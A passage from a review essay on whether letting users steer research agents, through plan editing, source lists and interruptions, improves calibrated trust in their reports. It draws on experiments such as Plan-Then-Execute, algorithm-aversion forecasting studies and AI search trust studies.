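There is less evidence that reports stay more focused when users intervene without being asked. In InterruptBench, agents often adopted corrections they hadn't asked for, but the tasks involved web navigation rather than research reports. In Ye and colleagues' test, Deep Cognition answered more questions correctly with help from graduate-level users, but the test didn't measure focus, and users could edit as well as interrupt.

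Nobody has yet compared answering an agent's questions with interrupting it, using the same agent and people who have research questions of their own. A fair test would have participants write down what they want before the run, then limit each of them to one of the two methods. It would also need to record topics they came to care about during the research, because if reports were scored only against the original list, a useful change of mind would count as a loss of focus.

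A product can offer both. ChatGPT sometimes asks questions at the start, and it lets users interrupt later. The agent's questions may even prompt users to intervene. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a question could lead the user to reconsider what they wanted. If the agent asks the heat pump user whether to include trials in detached houses, the question may remind them to mention that they live in a flat.

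## Whether control leads users to trust reports rightly

Users who choose an agent's sources, edit its plan and answer its questions may well trust its report more than users who only type a request. The extra trust helps them only when the report is reliable.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. The heat pump user might doubt a report and still act on it because an installer's offer ends tomorrow, or believe it and check the figures anyway. Calibration also depends on whether the report is right. If users either accept or reject each report, there are four possible outcomes:

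| | User accepts it | User rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Report is right** | The user benefits | A good report goes to waste |
| **Report is wrong** | The user is misled | The user avoids the error |

A control can make users more accepting without making them better judges. Suppose 70 of 100 reports are right, and users without any control accept 60% of them whether they are right or wrong. The table compares this with a control that raises acceptance of everything to 80%, and one that raises it only for right reports and lowers it for wrong ones:

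| | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| Control that raises all acceptance | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 62 |
| Control that improves judgement | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 74 |

Raising all acceptance increases the number of good decisions from 54 to 62, but only because most of the reports were right to begin with. If only 30 of the 100 had been right, the same change would have lowered it from 46 to 38. A better measure of judgement is the difference between two acceptance rates:

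D = share of right reports accepted − share of wrong reports accepted

D is 0 in the first two rows and 40 percentage points in the third. Calculating D requires knowing which reports were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a record of accept and reject decisions alone doesn't show whether users checked the results they accepted.

### Plan-Then-Execute

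The most direct experiment on control and calibrated trust used everyday tasks rather than research reports. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people completed six tasks with a GPT-3.5 agent in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of 60 to 64. One group only received the agent's plan and results. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. A third could control the execution by approving each action, asking the agent to try again or specifying the action themselves. The last group could do both. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

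The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the plan covered every requirement and included all the necessary details. The last four columns give the percentage of people who ended up with a correct result:

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
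| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

User involvement helped correct two faults. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Some people who could edit the plan split the step and got both transactions done. Those who controlled only the execution couldn't change the plan, and none of them succeeded. The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked its actions corrected this more often than those who didn't, though more than three-quarters of those who checked still ended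 up with a wrong result.

Editing also damaged plans that were already good. A plan that starts with the top score can only stay the same or get worse, so some drop was unavoidable once people made editing mistakes. But in the alarm task, the results also got worse, falling from 95% correct when people weren't involved to 75% when they edited the plan.

The researchers don't report which edits caused the damage, but deletions are a likely cause. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added and split steps combined, and deleting a step also removed the details listed under it. Some participants found the plans too detailed. Someone researching heat pumps could lose details in a similar way by shortening "find performance over a full year, including backup heating" to "find performance". The agent would then have no reason to prefer the figure of 3.4 to the 3.7 that leaves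 out the backup heater.

### Why involvement didn't improve calibration

He and colleagues expected that editing a plan would make people think critically, much as debugging a program does. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as calibrated when people trusted a plan with a score of 5 or distrusted one with a lower score. Trust was calibrated in about half of all cases, whether or not people could edit the plan. On the alarm task, calibration was significantly worse among people who could edit.

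The average was so low because people who couldn't edit trusted flawed plans as often as good ones. According to a calculation from the paper's figures, they trusted 87% of each, which makes D zero. The flawed plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the task required, so they looked as trustworthy as the good ones.

This measure is weak because it compares trust with the plan's score instead of the result. The credit card plan scored only 3 but led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so the people who trusted it were mostly right. The trip plan scored 5 but led to a correct result 6% of the time. Across all the tasks, about a third of the runs with a top-scoring plan ended in a wrong result, so even someone who judges plans perfectly can't tell from the plan alone whether to trust the result. These runs usually failed because the agent filled in a detail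 incorrectly or didn't produce a valid action.

The researchers also asked whether people trusted the execution, and compared their answers with the results. Trust was calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases in all four groups, excluding cases where an edit had made the plan worse. On the currency task, everyone who couldn't edit the plan got a wrong result, and more than half of them trusted it.

Users can fix a fault in a plan without getting better at judging which results to trust. Someone who splits the currency step improves that result but learns nothing about the other plans, and someone who overlooks the fault has no reason to become more suspicious. Involvement in a stage made people less confident in it and increased their mental effort, but their doubts weren't concentrated on the incorrect results.

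A stronger model would make different mistakes. People also considered all three tasks with flawed plans risky, so the experiment can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Participants had no chance to learn from long experience with the agent.

### People accept what they can adjust

Older experiments on forecasting give the best reason to think that control increases acceptance. People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its answers.

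In a laboratory experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 students had ranked in a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could earn money for accuracy and use a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose the model, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely, 73% did.

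The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust it. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. People allowed only 2 points adjusted it by 1.3 on average. A company could therefore make its system more acceptable by adding a control that changes very little.

Accepting the model more helped people in these experiments because it forecast better than they did. A third study, of 818 people, let participants choose a method for a second round of forecasts and compared their errors. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted it without limit and 24.5 for those who ignored it. People who had been able to adjust the model in the first round were also more satisfied and rated it more highly relative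 to themselves.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, replicated the main result with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. The share who chose the model rose from 51% to 74% when participants could adjust its predictions slightly. Showing them how the model worked had no significant effect on that choice. Of the 68 people who made smaller errors than the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so some users evidently improved on its answers.

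Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a less encouraging result with the student forecasting task. They let 292 people choose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and told them both were equally accurate. Some participants had to accept the forecast they received, while others could adjust it.

People chose the model 73% of the time when they could adjust its forecasts, compared with 66% when they could not. Being able to adjust also raised their confidence in their final forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100, although their average error grew slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 points. They corrected the model's worst forecasts less often than the others (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts.

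In the earlier experiments, letting people adjust the forecasts helped because it persuaded them to use a better forecaster. Here both forecasters were equally good, so there was no such gain to offset the harm from bad adjustments. A research agent's users could be in either position. Accepting a mediocre report may help someone who would otherwise rely on a manufacturer's brochure but harm someone who would otherwise read the government trial.

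### Links and confident wrong answers

Other features can raise trust without giving users any control. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which a representative sample of 4,927 American adults read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers varied the presentation of the answers but not the information in them, so differences in trust came from the presentation. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy.

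| What participants saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| An AI label instead of ordinary search results | Lower |
| Links to references | Higher, whether or not the links were valid |
| Colours marking the AI's certainty | Lower, even when some marked high certainty |
| An explanation of how AI search works | None on average |
| A low share of users who found the answer helpful, instead of a high one | Lower |

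Reference links increased trust in AI answers equally whether the links were correct or broken and made up, so people's trust was clearly miscalibrated. The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers than people who saw AI answers without links. But people who trusted the answers more tended to spend less time on them.

None of these features let people choose sources, edit a plan or redirect a run, but a site list could have a similar effect to links. If every citation in the heat pump report leads to gov.uk pages, the report looks well supported even where it misstates their content.

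*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes a research agent that gives confidence scores to individual sections or claims, which are meant to help users decide what to verify. But if people respond to the scores as they did to the certainty colours, they might trust the whole report less, including the parts with high scores.

A much smaller study shows how confidence can grow while accuracy falls. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and let them use web search, a chatbot or both. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources. The researchers took the correct answers from systematic reviews of medical evidence, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7:

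| Question | Correct before → after | Confidence before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% → 36% | 1.4 → 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | 77% → 100% | 3.8 → 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% → 95% | 2.8 → 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% → 14% | 2.1 → 5.5 |

Confidence rose most on the two questions where answers got worse after people searched. Many of the earlier correct answers were probably guesses, so people may not have abandoned something they knew, but they ended up firmly believing the wrong answer.

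Mayerhofer and colleagues found that participants misplaced their trust especially when they used the chatbot, which often gave answers that seemed perfect. The chatbot can't explain all of the misplaced trust, because only 14% of participants relied on it alone for the antioxidant question and 5% for the traction question. Most used both the chatbot and search. They wrote their own queries and decided which pages to open, so they had more control over the search than a research agent's user has, but they still became confident in wrong answers.

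### The case that control gives false assurance

These results support the argument that control leads users to accept more wrong reports. Users who have steered a report feel more confident in it, and they check it less because they feel they have already done their part. But their steering leaves many errors in place, and they are no better at recognising those errors.

There is good evidence that steering raises confidence when people can change the answer itself, as they could in the forecasting experiments, but the evidence for other kinds of control is weak. Changing the answer is closest to editing a finished report. Choosing what goes into the system seems to matter less. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) found that people became more willing to use an algorithm when they chose how to train it, but not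 when they changed its inputs. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also found that influence over an algorithm's inputs reduced aversion less than influence over its output.

A site list controls inputs, so it may raise acceptance only a little. Plan editing is harder to classify. In the experiment by He and colleagues, involvement had no significant effect on general trust in the agent and made people less confident. This contradicts the argument's premise, at least for laborious editing of step-by-step plans.

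The claim that steering leaves errors in place has stronger support. An agent limited to a list of sites can still misreport a permitted page, and a good plan can still lead to a wrong result. This is clear without psychological experiments, but the experiments with plans and forecasts confirm that users can also add errors of their own.

It is less clear whether users get better at recognising errors. They didn't in the experiments on plans and forecasts, but they had little information to help them spot errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants saw only the nine facts that the model had already used, and never found out how accurate their forecasts were. A research agent's user can open the cited trial and may know something about the subject that the agent doesn't.

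The claim that steering makes people check less has the weakest support. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some people with high trust in chatbots accepted answers without checking them, even when they had the tools to do so, or asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer. Others treated one agreeing source as enough. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that people clicked an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. These findings suggest that people check less when they trust an answer or receive one ready-made, but they don't compare people who steered a system with people who didn't.

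Even if the whole argument holds, greater acceptance isn't always harmful. Let p be the share of reports that are right, B the benefit of accepting a right one and H the harm of accepting a wrong one. If a control raises acceptance of both kinds by the same amount, the user gains on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

With 70% of reports right, this holds as long as a wrong report does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

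People can also be too sceptical. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and students at the West Point military academy identified aircraft with advice from an algorithm. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, with rejection rates of about 45%. If users of research agents behave like this, a control that makes them more accepting could help. The health study suggests that people are instead too accepting, since most participants were confident afterwards in whatever answer they had found.

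### What users can learn by steering

The best reply to the false-assurance argument is that choosing sources and checking plans teaches users where a report may fail. Someone who limits the agent to gov.uk knows that the report may miss a university trial, and someone who deletes the step on installation knows that it won't give the full cost. Users who never saw a plan or a list of sources would have to find these gaps in the finished text, where missing evidence is hard to notice.

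The way people use sources offers some support for this. In *CARE* (2026), a qualitative study that compared Google with chatbots, all participants checked at least two sources when they searched with Google. One said that being able to open each link gave them the most control over what information to take in. Another looked first for addresses ending in .edu when choosing between sources, but didn't apply that standard to a chatbot's fluent summary, saying "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it".

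A field study of a research assistant called AVA suggests that clear limits on sources can also help. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month study of more than 2,200 policy and development professionals. AVA searches a library of over 4,000 World Bank reports and cites the exact page for its claims. When the library doesn't support an answer, AVA declines to give one and briefly explains why. In interviews, users said these refusals helped them understand what AVA covered, and they attributed their trust to the institution behind the reports and to the page citations.

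But AVA's developers chose the library, so users weren't controlling the sources. The study also relied on users' own descriptions of their trust, so it shows what they considered good reasons to trust the system, not whether they trusted its right answers more than its wrong ones.

The reply is convincing for gaps that users create or can see in a plan, but much less so for errors that arise later. For example, the heat pump user can't tell from the site list or plan that the agent will use a figure that leaves out backup heating. Control could therefore improve trust in a report's scope while giving false assurance about its claims. Users can guard against this by checking the few figures the conclusion depends on, even when they chose every site themselves.

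### Which controls researchers have tested

No controlled experiment appears to have measured how source restrictions, plan editing or redirection affects calibrated trust in research reports. The closest evidence is on plan editing, which He and colleagues tested directly, but on everyday tasks with a definite correct result. The nearest evidence on source restrictions, from Karnatak and colleagues, lacks a comparison group without the restriction. There is even less evidence on redirection, because the people who tried InterDeepResearch rated how well they could steer it, not whether its reports were right.

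Recent work on agents treats the question as open. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies to find which ways of presenting an agent's reliability lead people to rely on it appropriately. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines how students new to agents adjust their trust and how much control they want, but the agent it studies is a general-purpose one that can send emails, write files and run commands.

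The forecasting experiments can't fill the gap. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that classic studies of reliance ask people to accept or override a single recommendation, while chatbot users reword questions, refine answers and combine parts of them. Research reports add another difficulty because each contains many claims, and a reader can reasonably accept some and reject others.

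A good experiment would pair people who have the same question. One person in each pair would choose the sources, edit the plan and redirect the agent, and both would then read the resulting report. Some reports would contain a planted error, such as a misreported figure or a missing trial. Because both people read the same report, any difference in which claims they accepted would come from having steered the agent. Other pairs would have only one of the three controls, to show whether each affects trust differently.
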